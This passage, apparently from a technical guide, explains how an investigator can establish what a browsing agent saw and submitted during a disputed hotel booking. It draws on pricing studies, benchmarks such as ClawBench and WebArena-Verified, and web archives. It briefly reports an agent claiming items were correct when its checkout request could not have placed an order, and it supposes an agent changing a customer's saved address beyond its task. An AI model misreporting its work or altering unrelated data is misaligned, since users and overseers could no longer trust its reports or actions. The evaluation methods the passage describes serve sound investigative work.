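After the replacement, the tool must recalculate the lengths and digests of the changed records and rebuild the index. A neutral expert with access to the sealed original can replay it and the redacted copy offline with the same clock and random seed. If the redacted copy has cache misses that the original doesn't, the redaction broke something.

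### Location, language and test groups

The hotel may have varied the page even among logged-in members, for example by location. CNN typically sends visitors from outside the United States to its international edition, according to *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (Weigle, Nelson and colleagues, 2023). The width of the browser window also determines which files CNN's main page loads. An investigator in another country with a smaller window could therefore get a different page than the agent did, even at the same minute.

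Sites that run A/B tests randomly assign visitors to different versions of a page, so even visitors who match in every other way can see different content. If the hotel was testing two cancellation labels in March, two members with the same history, location and browser could have seen different terms.

### The Instacart price study

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) shows how much prices on Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, can differ between shoppers. The think tank ran five tests in September 2025 with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. In each test, shoppers chose the same store and added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets at the same time. They took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying.

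Of 437 participants, 193 sent screenshots complete enough to use. Others had picked the wrong package size or store, or had items missing. More than half of the submissions were unusable despite live instructions, which is a good reason to have software capture the page rather than rely on users' screenshots.

Shoppers saw different prices for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper.

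Most shoppers fell into groups that saw identical prices for every item. At a Target store in Saint Paul, nearly all belonged to one of seven groups. Age, income, gender, race and earlier use of Instacart did not explain the prices. This fits Instacart's statement that it assigned shoppers at random, though 193 people across five tests are too few to rule out a small effect from these traits. Location probably doesn't explain the prices either, because the researchers found the same pattern when they gathered participants in one room.

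Some shoppers saw the same price but different discounts. Every shopper at one Safeway in Washington could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price beside it ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. An investigator who compares only the final price would miss this difference.

The study also shows why one later visit is weak evidence about a test group. In Seattle, 8% of the shoppers got the lowest basket total. If that was the true share, ten new shoppers would have had a 43% chance of all missing it (0.92¹⁰), and it would take 36 shoppers to bring that chance down to 5%. Reloading the page in one browser may not help, because the site may keep that browser in the same group. The test may also have ended by June, in which case no later visit would reveal it.

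On 22 December 2025, within weeks of the study's publication, Instacart said it was ending its tests of how much shoppers would pay (Fortune, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025). It said shoppers at the same store would now see the same item prices at the same time. Retailers can still set different prices for different stores, and Instacart still offers promotions and discounts. If someone repeated the study today and found equal prices, that would not cast doubt on the screenshots from September.

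### Price notices as evidence

New laws may help identify some pages whose prices differ by visitor. Since 10 November 2025, New York has required most companies that set individual prices using customers' personal data to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" near the price. In January 2026, the New York Attorney General warned in *Attorney General James Demands Answers from Instacart about Algorithmic Pricing* that Instacart might be breaking this law, because customers could see its notice only by clicking on fine print. If an agent never clicked there, its recording might not contain the notice.

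According to Newsmax's *N.Y. AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Price Test Info* (2026), Instacart also said in its notice that some prices "may vary based on randomized tests". The New York law covers prices set using personal data, which a purely random test doesn't need, so a page without a notice may still have shown different prices to different visitors. Groundwork Collaborative points out that a notice doesn't show whether the data raised or lowered the price.

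The rules are still changing:

- Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey passed bans in 2026 on using personal data to set certain prices. Mondaq's *New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act Prohibits Surveillance Pricing For Groceries* explains that New Jersey's ban covers only groceries and related products. It also reports that California's attorney general is examining such pricing in several industries, including travel.
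- From July 2027, many other online sellers in Connecticut will have to label a price that they raised using personal data, according to the National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*.
- The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy under which companies should disclose that a price is personalised, and on what basis, if consumers wouldn't expect it. Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't treat all personalised pricing as unlawful.
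- New York City's council approved a ban on 12 November 2026, as Berg (2026), in *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*, reports.

An investigator should look up which rules applied to the site on the day of the session, because a notice on the page in June may reflect a law that was not yet in force in March.

### Pages that only an agent receives

A site may also be able to tell that its visitor is an AI agent. *FP-Agent* (2026) examines how seven browsing agents differ in their browser traits and behaviour on a page, to help websites distinguish them. *A Whole New World* argues that agents are easier to recognise than people because they look more alike, and warns that a site could show them a page that human visitors never see. Both works concern what is technically possible, so neither is evidence that any particular hotel detects agents or shows them different pages.

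There is better evidence that agents and people cause different material to load on the same page. *Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram and colleagues, 2026) compared which tracking organisations two browsing agents and 26 people encountered at the same addresses. The agents encountered 82–87% of the trackers that the people did, but the people encountered only 48–49% of the trackers that the agents did.

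Much of this gap probably comes from how the agents browsed. They typically stayed on a page for about 25 seconds, compared with 5 to 7 seconds for the people. When the researchers cut the agents' visits to the same length, the excess disappeared for one agent and shrank for the other. In a separate test on 445 sites, one agent explicitly accepted cookies 201 times and rejected them once. On the sites where the researchers could compare clicks, scripts from an average of 9.2 new outside domains loaded within ten seconds of a confirmed consent click, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click.

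The study measured trackers, so it doesn't show how often prices or terms differ. But its findings mean that a person who rejects cookies in June may run different scripts from those the agent ran in March, even if the site treats the person and the agent alike.

Sites can also respond differently to automated revisits. Sakib and colleagues found that, on inner pages people had also visited, sites refused at most 0.4% of requests from people, none from agents, and 3.9–7.2% from three crawlers that used standard Playwright. If the investigator's testing tool gets an error page, the site may be reacting to the tool.

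A person's later visit to the page therefore cannot refute the agent's recording. If the hotel's lawyer opens the room page and finds "non-refundable", the hotel may have changed its terms, offered the recorded terms only to members, tested different labels on different visitors or treated the agent differently. The customer may also have forged the recording, but the lawyer's visit doesn't make that more likely than the other explanations. The hotel could make a stronger case with its own logs of what it sent to the agent's session on 3 March. The recording can support a claim about what the agent received, but it can't show that the hotel promised everyone the same terms.

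### What to record about the visitor

An operator can save a short description of the visitor with each page. For step 9 it might look like this:

```
{"step": 9, "account": "ACCOUNT-1", "logged_in": true, "member_level": "silver",
 "country": "DE", "currency": "EUR", "time_zone": "Europe/Berlin",
 "language_sent": "en-GB", "language_shown": "en",
 "browser": "Chrome 145", "window": "1280x800", "agent_named_itself": false,
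 "cookie_banner": "accepted all at step 2",
 "labels": {"cancel_test": "B", "rate_group": "M2"}}
```

The account entry holds a placeholder, and the operator keeps the real name separately. The country should be the location of the network address that the site saw, which for a rented browser may be far from the user. The language has two entries because a site can ignore the browser's preference. The browser entry should come from what the browser sent, since the agent's settings may differ.

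The labels are the most useful entries for identifying a test group. They often appear in cookies, in responses or in variables that the page's scripts use. The recorder can't identify the important ones in advance, so it should save all of them and replace only those that identify the user or give access to the account. The investigator may not know what "B" means, but can ask the hotel which terms it showed to visitors in group B of "cancel_test" on 3 March. That question is much harder to answer vaguely than one about what the page usually displayed. If a second recording from the same week has the same label and terms, it supports the first.

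For expensive purchases, the operator can also have a second browser, without a login, open and save the room page at the same moment. This provides the logged-out page from March that the three attempts lack. If both pages offer free cancellation, the offer didn't depend on the login. If only the agent's page does, the membership may be the cause, but the second browser could also have been in a different test group, so the operator should save that browser's test-group labels too.

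## Purchases, bookings and other actions that change server data

A page can be replayed using only what the website sent to the browser, but the result of a booking also depends on server state, which no browser recording contains. For example, a hotel's website accepts a booking only if the room is free, the price still applies and the payment goes through.

### What happens at step 12

In the action log, step 12 is a single click. In the recorded traffic, it might be four exchanges:

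```
1  GET   hotel.example/api/availability?room=214&from=2026-07-10&nights=2
   200   {"free":true,"price":142}
2  POST  hotel.example/api/checkout-token
   200   {"token":"q7d3"}
3  POST  pay.example/confirm     amount=142.00, card details, key=5f0a
   200   {"status":"authorised","payment":"P-8841"}
4  POST  hotel.example/bookings  room=214, rule=FC-48, token=q7d3, payment=P-8841
   302   redirect to /bookings/H-5521
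```

The token in the second exchange is a one-time form token. The hotel's server creates and stores it, then accepts it only once, so that a double click doesn't book two rooms. The reply to the fourth request redirects the browser to a confirmation page with the booking number H-5521.

| Exchange | What a replay reproduces | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Availability check | the answer "free" from 3 March | whether the room is free now |
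| Form token | the token "q7d3" | whether the hotel would accept it again |
| Payment | the status "authorised" | whether the hotel ever collected the money |
| Booking | the confirmation page | whether booking H-5521 still exists |

An offline replay of a hotel booking would display the confirmation page even if the hotel had deleted the booking an hour after making it. With loose request matching, the page may appear even if the investigator has typed a different guest's name. With strict matching, a request can fail even if the investigator enters the same details, because some payment forms encrypt the card details with fresh random data each time, so the request differs from the recorded one.

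Reading the fourth request in the recording is usually more informative than replaying it. Here it contains "FC-48", so the agent's browser requested a booking under that cancellation rule. Some sites send only a room number and look up the rule on the server, in which case the request doesn't include the terms.

If the investigator sends a copy of the fourth request to the live site, the hotel will probably refuse it, because the token is used up and the session has ended. If the investigator instead uses an action replay, which repeats the clicks in a browser, the page fetches a new token and makes a new payment, and the hotel books another room.

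### Idempotency keys

Payment companies use a related protection based on idempotency. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) notes that GET, PUT and DELETE are idempotent under the HTTP standard, but POST, the usual method for bookings, is not. If a POST request times out, the sender can't tell whether the server processed it, and sending it again may create a duplicate.

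To make the second attempt safe, the sender puts a unique random value, the idempotency key, in the request and uses the same value when it tries again. The draft recommends these reactions:

| When the key arrives | What the server should do |
|---|---|
| for the first time | process the request |
| again, after the first request has finished | return the earlier result |
| again, while the first request is still running | return error 409 |
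| again, with different data | return error 422 |

Stripe and Adyen use a header with this name, and PayPal has its own version. If the payment company's reply at step 12 had been lost, the payment script could have resent the third request with the key "5f0a", and the customer would have paid only once.

A key designed for retries within seconds gives little protection in June:

- A freshly loaded page normally creates a new key, so the payment company treats the repeated clicks as a new purchase.
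- Servers may delete old keys, and each one sets its own time limit.
- Not every server supports keys. Jena and Dalal warn that a sender can't assume a server will respect one without knowing so in advance. Their draft expired in April 2026 and is not a finished standard.
- A key on the payment doesn't cover the booking. The fourth request has no key, so the hotel might create a second booking even if the payment company recognised the repeat.

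Sending the exact payment request again with its old key could return the result from March, which would be useful evidence. But if the payment company has deleted the key, the same request could charge the card again, and the investigator can't tell beforehand which will happen. Asking the company to look up the payment is safer. On many sites, the hotel's server contacts the payment company directly, so the browser recording doesn't contain a key.

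### Ways to test a booking without making one

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay from the recording only | recorded traffic and an offline machine | the confirmation page of 3 March | it shows a confirmation whatever the hotel did later |
| Live page with all writing requests blocked | a rule against POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE | parts of the current form | the page may not work, and some sites change data through GET |
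| The site's test environment | access from the hotel, and test card numbers | how the booking software handles success and errors | its prices, rules and software may differ from the public site's |
| A clone reset to a saved database | a working copy of the site | whether the agent finishes a booking, and what it changes | its rules may not match the hotel's |
| Live run stopped before the final submission | knowledge of which request commits the user | what the agent would submit today | an earlier request may already commit something |

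The first method is safe only if unmatched requests fail, because otherwise a cache miss on the fourth request could send the hotel a real booking.

A test environment is the best way to find out how the hotel's software behaves, for example whether it creates a booking before the payment clears. But the hotel controls access, so an outside investigator needs the hotel's cooperation. The environment may also run the June version of the software.

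With a clone, the tester can check the database itself. In *WebHarbor* (2026), each run starts from a fresh copy of a frozen database. When the agent finishes, a program compares the database with its initial state. It requires the changes the task asked for and rejects changes to unrelated tables, rows or fields. If the task was only to look something up, the database must be unchanged. On a hotel clone, this would catch an agent that booked the right room but also changed the customer's saved address.

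### Why blocking every write breaks the page

The name POST suggests that a request changes something, but most POST requests on a shopping or booking site don't place an order. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as purchases, reservations and applications, on 144 live websites. Apart from the final submissions, they counted 177,687 requests that used one of the four writing methods:

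| Purpose of the request | Share |
|---|---|
| Tracking and advertising | 57.1% |
| Bot checks, and page data that the site requests through POST | 41.5% |
| Login | 0.7% |
| Shopping cart and session | 0.2% |
| Checking a form | 0.2% |
| Requests with words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment" | 0.26% |

The last group had 464 requests. The researchers inspected them by hand and found requests that loaded payment forms or previewed prices, but none that irreversibly completed a task.

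If an investigator blocked all these requests, losing the advertising would matter little. Losing the second group would matter much more, because a site that can't complete its bot check may refuse the visitor, and a page that fetches its prices through POST would show no prices. On the hotel site, the rule would stop step 12 at the second request, before the page received its form token.

Zhang and colleagues selected the tasks behind these shares for safe testing. They excluded tasks with several irreversible writes in a row, so other sites may have more intermediate requests that commit the user to something.

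### Stopping just before the final request

Instead of blocking by method, Zhang and colleagues block one particular request for each task:

1. A person carries out the task and identifies the request that would complete it. The researchers save its address pattern, method and required fields.
2. The agent does the same task on the live site. A program connected to the browser's debugging interface lets the other traffic through.
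3. If the agent's browser sends a request that matches the saved description, the program stores its contents and blocks it.
4. A language model compares the agent's session with the person's and marks it as a pass or a fail.

In the human runs, the program blocked every final request it was supposed to block and didn't block any page navigation by mistake. However, the people in those runs had followed the same route that the researchers used to write the description. An agent may find another way to order, such as an express checkout button, that sends a different request.

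The interception is also distinct from a pass. It happened in 111 of the 1,224 agent runs, while the published success rates correspond to 215 passes, so at least 104 runs passed without it. The scoring rules allow this when something stops the agent at an accepted end point. Counting the intercepted requests and checking their contents is therefore a better way to measure how often agents submit an order than counting passes.

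Two cases in the paper show why the contents of the intercepted request matter. On the cosmetics site Soko Glam, an agent put the right products in the cart, but its session ended while it was typing the address. A preliminary request with an empty address, city and telephone number had still triggered the interception. On DoorDash, an agent concluded that "Both items are correct" and continued to the checkout. The request its browser sent there lacked the cart's identifier, so it couldn't have placed an order.

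The automatic verdicts need checking too. Zhang and colleagues report that the judging model agreed with human reviewers on 85% of GPT-5.4's 153 runs. But the model passed 10 runs, the reviewers passed 13, and the two disagreed on 23, so they didn't agree on a single pass. Agreement was much better for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 47 shared passes and 10 disagreements. When a single booking is in dispute, the investigator should read the intercepted request instead of relying on a model's verdict.

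The hotel's step 12 would be a poor fit for this method because it changes server data several times in a row. If the investigator blocked only the fourth request, the third would already have authorised a payment of 142 euros. The program has to stop at the third request, but the booking request needs the payment number, so the investigator never sees it. Even the request for a form token may prevent other guests from booking the room for a few minutes.

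A stopped run also gets no reply from the hotel. It can show that the agent would have submitted a booking for room 214 in June, but the hotel might have rejected the booking because of the card, the price or the dates.

### Judging the recorded request with WebArena Verified

An investigator can judge the request that the browser sent in March, without repeating the booking. El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) offer a tested method for this in the benchmark *WebArena Verified*. They audited all 812 tasks of the original WebArena, repaired faulty checks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced text searches with comparisons that recognise different ways of writing the same date or amount. ServiceNow released the public package, *WebArena-Verified*, in January 2026.

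The package scores a finished session from two files: the agent's answer in a fixed format and a HAR file of the traffic. According to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, it extracts each request's address, method and status code, the page that the request came from, and whether the request opened a page or changed data. It then looks for a request that matches the expected one. For the hotel, the expected request could look like this:

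```
{"evaluator": "NetworkEventEvaluator",
 "last_event_only": false,
 "expected": {
   "url": "https://hotel.example/bookings",
   "http_method": "POST",
   "event_type": "modification",
   "post_data": {"room": "214", "rule": "FC-48"},
   "response_status": 302}}
```

ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator* describes the comparison. The address can match exactly, by its beginning or by a pattern, and the tester can list volatile parameters to ignore. Headers and posted data can be part of the comparison too. Two of the defaults would cause trouble in the hotel case:

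- The expected status is 200 unless the tester changes it. Many sites answer a successful form with a redirect, status 302, and answer a faulty one with status 200 and the same form with an error message. The default could therefore reject a successful booking.
- The program checks only the last matching request. If the agent had booked twice, the check could pass without revealing the first booking. The investigator should count all the matching requests.

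The investigator also has to decide what the right request would have been. A benchmark task's author already knows this, but in the dispute the investigator has to take the expected room, dates and price limit from the user's instructions to the agent, and should write them down before looking at the traffic.

The result file contains the actual request, the same request with standardised values, and the expected request. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation Results*, it also holds checksums of the scoring program and the task data. If two people reach different verdicts on the same recording, they can compare checksums to see whether they used different versions of the program or data.

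El Hattami and colleagues report that the audit reduced false negatives, which are correct runs that the checks mark as failures, by about 11% for the one baseline agent they tested. That doesn't mean the agent's score rose by 11 points. The audit also turned some passes into failures. In an example from ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, an agent is supposed to look up some data but only opens the right page. It passed the original check, which tested only the address, but fails the new one.

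Outside users still found problems. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) rejected 42 of 623 single-site tasks as ambiguous, underspecified or impossible to complete reliably. *Web$hell* (2026) could run only 789 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data failed to download. Scores on the "Hard" subset can also cover different tasks, because the subset has 137 tasks in the benchmark's paper but 258 in the public package.

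### Why the method survives a redesign

WebArena's original checks often looked for particular elements on a page, so a redesign could break them. A check that examines the request sent to the server usually still works if a hotel moves its "Confirm booking" button to the foot of the page, because the request stays the same. The check would fail if the hotel changed the request's URL or renamed the form fields, but only for new sessions. Investigators can score sessions already recorded again at any time without contacting the hotel.

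The drawback of this stability is that the check no longer covers the outcome. After the agent had finished, many of the original checks opened the site and read the result from a page. According to the 2025 paper, the revised benchmark verifies the server's data for tasks that change it, but the public documentation describes only checks of the traffic and the agent's answer.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* tests an agent that calls a site's programming interface instead of clicking, and criticises the traffic check for missing actions that succeeded. To confirm that an agent has created a forum post, the check may require a particular POST request and a 302 reply, but the agent can create the same post through another request. The researchers went back to checking outcomes for their own comparison. They had an interest in doing so, because the traffic check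 would have failed their agent, but the objection is sound. An investigator should not conclude that there was no booking just because the expected request is missing.

An accepted request can also have no lasting effect. A hotel may confirm a booking and then cancel it because the payment fails or the room was sold twice. Some sites accept a request first and process it later, so even an accurate "thank you" page may appear before the site has decided whether to fulfill the request. *WebPageBench* (2026) avoids much of this uncertainty on its artificial sites by scoring agents from each site's own event log. A real hotel probably keeps a similar log, but customers can't see it without the hotel's help.

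### Combining the request, the reply and the order record

The investigator therefore needs the recorded request, the server's reply and the site's own record of the order. The customer can find that record in their account or in the confirmation email. A customer in the EU can also ask the hotel for the personal data it holds about them, which should include the booking.

| Recorded request | Recorded reply | Order record in June | Likely explanation | What to check next |
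|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | redirect to H-5521 | H-5521, cancelled by the customer in June | the agent made the booking | whether the terms agree |
| present | redirect to H-5521 | none | the hotel cancelled or removed the booking, or the customer is in the wrong account | emails and card statement |
| present | none | booking from 14:08 | the hotel processed the request, but the reply got lost | whether the agent tried again and booked twice |
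| present | form with an error message | none | the hotel refused the booking | what the agent told its user |
| missing | missing | booking from 14:08 | the recorder missed the request, or someone else made the booking | gaps in the recording, and the hotel's log of the session |

When the sources conflict, the best one depends on the question. The request is the best evidence of what the agent's browser submitted, and the reply shows how the hotel's server responded at the time. The order record is the best evidence of whether a booking exists now, but it is weaker evidence of what the terms were in March, because the hotel can edit it.

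The hotel and its customer disagree about the terms. Suppose the request contains "FC-48", the reply confirms H-5521, and the order record in June reads "non-refundable". The hotel may have changed the record after March, its server may have applied a rule other than the one requested from the start, or the customer may have altered the recording. The investigator can conclude that the recording and the order record conflict, but not yet which is right. The next step is to ask the hotel for a dated history of changes to H-5521.

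The confirmation email may settle the question sooner. It normally has a digital signature from the sender's mail system, which anyone can check while the matching public key is available. If an email with the words "free cancellation" has a valid signature from the hotel's domain, it is stronger evidence than the recording, because the customer couldn't have produced it alone. Companies occasionally replace these keys, so someone should check the signature early and keep a copy of the key.

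An operator can also create an order record that the hotel can't edit. After step 12, the agent opens "My bookings" and saves the page, which shows the booking number, price and terms. If the booking is still pending, the hotel may not have decided whether to accept it, so the agent should save the page again a day later.

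## When nothing was recorded: reconstructing a page from public archives

Suppose the hotel agent's operator saved only the action log. The customer then has a web address, a date and a list of clicks, but no image of any page. A web archive may still have a copy of the hotel's public cancellation terms from around 3 March, because web archives crawl the public web and keep what the servers return.

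### Looking up captures near a date

The largest public archive is the Wayback Machine, which belongs to the Internet Archive, an American non-profit library. Most people use its calendar, but an investigator learns more from its index, which programs can query through an interface called the CDX API. For the hotel's terms page, the relevant columns might look like this:

```
time (UTC)       status  digest
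20260118091204   200     K3QD...
20260220174511   200     M7RA...
20260314052230   200     M7RA...
20260402110846   200     X2LP...
```

The captures of 20 February and 14 March have the same digest, so the archive received identical files on both days. The status column distinguishes successful responses from the redirects and errors that an archive also stores. In late 2022, Weigle and colleagues found 483,611 entries for CNN's homepage at the Internet Archive since April 2015, but only 172,776 successful responses over nearly the same period.

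Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes large crawls for research, has a separate index for each crawl, which the investigator can use to download a single record. That record may not be independent of a Wayback Machine capture. According to Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), the Wayback Machine has taken in Common Crawl data from recent years, so the same capture can appear in both.

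Most public archives also support Memento, an extension of HTTP for requesting old versions of a page. Aturban and colleagues describe its two headers. The investigator's program sends the date it wants, and the archive replies with the date of the capture it is serving:

```
Accept-Datetime:   Tue, 03 Mar 2026 14:06:31 GMT
Memento-Datetime:  Sat, 14 Mar 2026 05:22:30 GMT
```

The TimeGate, the service that chooses the capture, commonly picks the one nearest in time, which here dates from 11 days after the booking. To also find the last capture before the session, the investigator needs the TimeMap, the archive's full list of captures for an address. MemGator, a tool that Weigle and colleagues used, collects these lists from many archives at once.

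### Bracketing the session

In the hotel case, the last capture before the session (20 February) and the first one after it (14 March) contain the same text: "Flexible rate: free cancellation until 48 hours before arrival. Saver rate: no refund." The page very probably had that text during the session on 3 March too. Otherwise, the hotel would have had to change the terms and then restore the old wording between the two captures.

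The chance that the text changed and then changed back between two matching captures depends on how often it changes. If changes come at random, with an average of λ in the gap, the chance of two or more is 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ). For terms that change once a year on average, this is about 0.2% for a gap of 22 days and 9% for a gap of 180 days. A room price may change every few days, so two matching captures three weeks apart are weak evidence of the price in between. The formula also doesn't cover planned exceptions, such as a one-week sale with its own terms.

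If the two captures differ, the server's Last-Modified header may help. It gives the time at which the server says the file last changed, and the Wayback Machine keeps it among the original headers. Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2014), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence*, set out rules for deciding whether an archived image already existed when an archive captured the page around it. The same reasoning works for a page and the date of a session:

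| Captures before and after | Last-Modified date in the later capture | What follows for 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| same text | any | the page very probably had this text |
| different text | before 3 March | the page already had the later text |
| different text | after 3 March | the page did not yet have the later text, and the earlier one is the most likely |
| different text | missing | the page may have had either text, or a third |

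The Last-Modified header is often missing, usually because the server builds the page for each visitor. Some servers set it to the current time in every response, which makes the date useless. A recent date may also reflect an unrelated change, such as a corrected telephone number elsewhere on the page, so the investigator still has to compare the wording.

Archive captures from long before and long after a session are weak evidence of what the page showed during it, even if the page looks like the kind that rarely changes. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) compared web pages cited in academic papers with their state when they were cited, and found that over 75% of the references led to content that had changed.

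Suppose the fourth capture of the hotel's terms, from 2 April, adds "Stays in July and August: no refund." That would mean the hotel changed its terms between 14 March and 2 April, which would explain why the room page says "non-refundable" in June. It would also make the customer's account more plausible, because in early March the public terms still allowed free cancellation for a July stay. Those terms don't show which rate the agent chose or what the hotel offered its members.

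### Why the room page is out of reach

The page the agent saw at step 9 would settle the question, but no public archive is likely to have it. A crawler has no access to the customer's account, so at best it would get the terms shown to an ordinary visitor. It would also have to find the page's URL, and probably no public page links to room 214 with two nights from 10 July already filled in.

The archive may have a capture of the room's page at its plain address, without dates. That capture could show photographs, the bed size and a line such as "from 120 euros". It can help with a dispute about a missing balcony, but probably not with one about the cancellation label, which depended on the dates, the rate and perhaps the account.

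### Pages with the right date and the wrong content

Even the public terms page can mislead, because an archive stores each file separately and reassembles the page when someone opens it. If the Wayback Machine has no copy of a file from the right moment, it uses the nearest one, from before or after. The result can be a page that never existed, which archivists call a temporal violation. The Wayback Machine's banner gives only the date of the HTML.

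CNN's homepage is the best-documented case. On 24 April 2015, CNN began loading most of its stories through scripts instead of putting them in the HTML. Heritrix, the Internet Archive's standard crawler, downloads files without running scripts, so it kept saving the HTML but rarely saved the files with the stories. When someone opened a capture later, the page's script requested its stories, and the archive supplied whichever copies were closest in time to the capture.

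Weigle and colleagues counted the captures in which the stories below the main one were more than two days away from the HTML:

| Date of the HTML | Captures | More than two days off |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April to 23 May 2015 | 788 | 724 (92%) |
| 23 May 2015 to 21 July 2016 | 17,017 | 14,178 (83%) |
| 21 July 2016 to 23 September 2022 | 154,917 | 526 (0.3%) |

The gap was largest on 8 October 2015, at 90 days. Captures from just before that date showed stories from 10 July, and captures from just after it showed stories from 6 January 2016, which had not yet been published in October.

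Sometimes the main story was wrong too. In a sample of 600 captures from September 2015 to July 2016, 45 had the same lead headline, "Fear is not strength", although their HTML files spanned almost ten months. The archive first captured the file that supplied this headline on 29 July 2016.

A reader had little chance of noticing, because CNN's homepage doesn't display the date and the stories looked ordinary. The Wayback Machine's "About this capture" panel lists a page's parts and their dates, but at the time of the study it left out the JSON files that scripts load.

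The improvement after July 2016 came from more frequent captures of the story files. It is enough for a reader who wants to know what was in the news that week, but may not be enough for one who needs to know a price. When the limit was one hour instead of two days, 61% of the later captures exceeded it.

Images and style sheets cause the same problem on older pages. WS-DL's *Evaluating the Temporal Coherence of Composite Mementos* (2015) shows a weather page from 9 December 2004 that reports light drizzle beside a cloudless radar image, which the archive captured nine months later. Ainsworth and his colleagues traced 128 embedded files on that page. The earliest was captured about two months before the HTML and the latest eight years after it, and 34 of the files were not in the archive.

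The three researchers then measured how common this is in *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015). They reassembled 82,425 archived pages, which needed 1.6 million embedded files, and found about 82% of those files in an archive. At most 38.7% of the pages were coherent in time, and at most 17.9% were both coherent and complete. Using several archives instead of one filled some gaps but made the pages less coherent, because the extra files often came from other dates.

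Those percentages count every file equally, so they overstate the risk for someone who needs only one paragraph. An old logo, for example, doesn't change the cancellation terms. But the CNN pages show that one wrong file can replace all the text that matters, and checking the images wouldn't reveal the error if they were all correct.

### Checking the capture time of every part

The investigator should save the list of captures before opening the page, because when the Wayback Machine tries to fill gaps from the live web, it can add files from June to the archive.

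1. **Read the HTML as the archive received it.** As in pywb, adding "id_" after the time in the address returns the original file. If the words "free cancellation" are in that file, the date in the banner applies to them. If they aren't, they came from another file with its own date. Weigle and colleagues found that when CNN loaded everything by script, the HTML contained at most 15 words of likely story text, so a nearly empty file is a warning.

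2. **List every part.** The investigator opens the page with the browser's network log running. Each part's final address contains a 14-digit capture time, and the Memento-Datetime header gives the same information. The log includes data that scripts request, which the archive's own panel may omit.

3. **Find the part that supplied the terms.** The investigator searches the responses for the wording, then looks up the other captures of that one file and brackets the session again with those.

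Suppose the hotel's page loads its terms through a script. The list for the capture of 14 March might then look like this:

| Part | Captured | Difference from the HTML |
|---|---|---|
| terms page (HTML) | 14 March 2026 | |
| style sheet | 2 November 2025 | 132 days earlier |
| logo | 11 August 2024 | 580 days earlier |
| terms data (JSON) | 9 June 2026 | 87 days later |

The style sheet and the logo are probably harmless. The last line means the page shows the hotel's June terms under a March date. The matching February and March digests wouldn't help either, because they would cover only an empty layout that hadn't changed.

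A part of the page may also have no capture time because it came from the live web. Ainsworth and colleagues found that the Wayback Machine sometimes redirects requests to the live web, and they treated the resulting files as not archived. An investigator should treat them the same way.

### What the archives don't have

The Internet Archive checked 5.4 million web addresses that the Pew Research Center had collected for a study of dead links. The Wayback Machine had about 72% of them. Another 18% were still online but not archived, and roughly 10% were neither.

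The 72% figure isn't the hotel customer's chance of finding the March terms, because an address counted as archived if the Wayback Machine had captured it at any time, even years away from the date in question. The sample came from Common Crawl and Wikipedia, so it favoured pages that crawlers can find. The check also relied on status codes, and some servers return an error page with the code for success. The Internet Archive attributes some gaps to login walls, paywalls, pages that depend heavily on JavaScript, and sites that block bots.

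The Wayback Machine also limits how many requests it accepts. When Garg and colleagues replayed the radio station page with the missing images, the archive began returning "429 Too Many Requests" errors after about 30 seconds. An investigator's program should slow down and retry after this error, and must not count it as a missing capture.

*TimeWarp*, the benchmark that imitates six eras of web design, gives two reasons for not running agents on the Wayback Machine. The archive holds a finite set of saved states, so an agent that goes anywhere else gets an error, and its rate limits rule out large or parallel tests without permission. The benchmark's developers did use the archive as a reference, but individual Wikipedia pages from 2001 were unavailable, so they had to extrapolate the article design from the main page.

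Re-running the agent on archived pages of the hotel's site could also mix pages from different dates. Each link leads to the capture of the next page that is closest in date, so the agent could read the terms from March and then reach a booking form from May.

### Sites that block archive crawlers

More sites have begun to restrict archiving, mainly because they fear that AI companies will take their content from the archived copies. Reddit announced in August 2025 that it would limit the Wayback Machine to its homepage. In January 2026 Harvard University's Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, examined the robots.txt files of 1,167 news websites, which site owners use to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. According to The Week's *The Internet Archive is in danger*, 241 sites in nine countries disallowed at least one of four crawlers linked to the Internet Archive, and USA Today Co. owned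 87% of those sites.

By May the practice had spread among local papers. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026) counts more than 340 local news sites doing this in the United States, many owned by five large publishers. This total and the earlier one cover different sets of sites, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

Publishers give different reasons for blocking the Wayback Machine. SAN's *More than 340 newspapers block the Wayback Machine* reports that The New York Times told Nieman Lab the archive gives AI companies and others unauthorised access to Times articles. The Baltimore Banner worries that chatbots will cite it improperly, according to Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026). No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the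 archive. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, says it already restricts bulk downloads.

These counts measure what publishers ask of crawlers, not how many captures were lost. A publisher can also restrict access to captures without blocking crawlers. The Guardian lets the crawlers in but has its articles filtered out of the Wayback Machine's public pages, so copies may exist that an investigator can't open. Paid databases such as ProQuest and LexisNexis may have the missing news articles, but they wouldn't have a hotel's cancellation terms.

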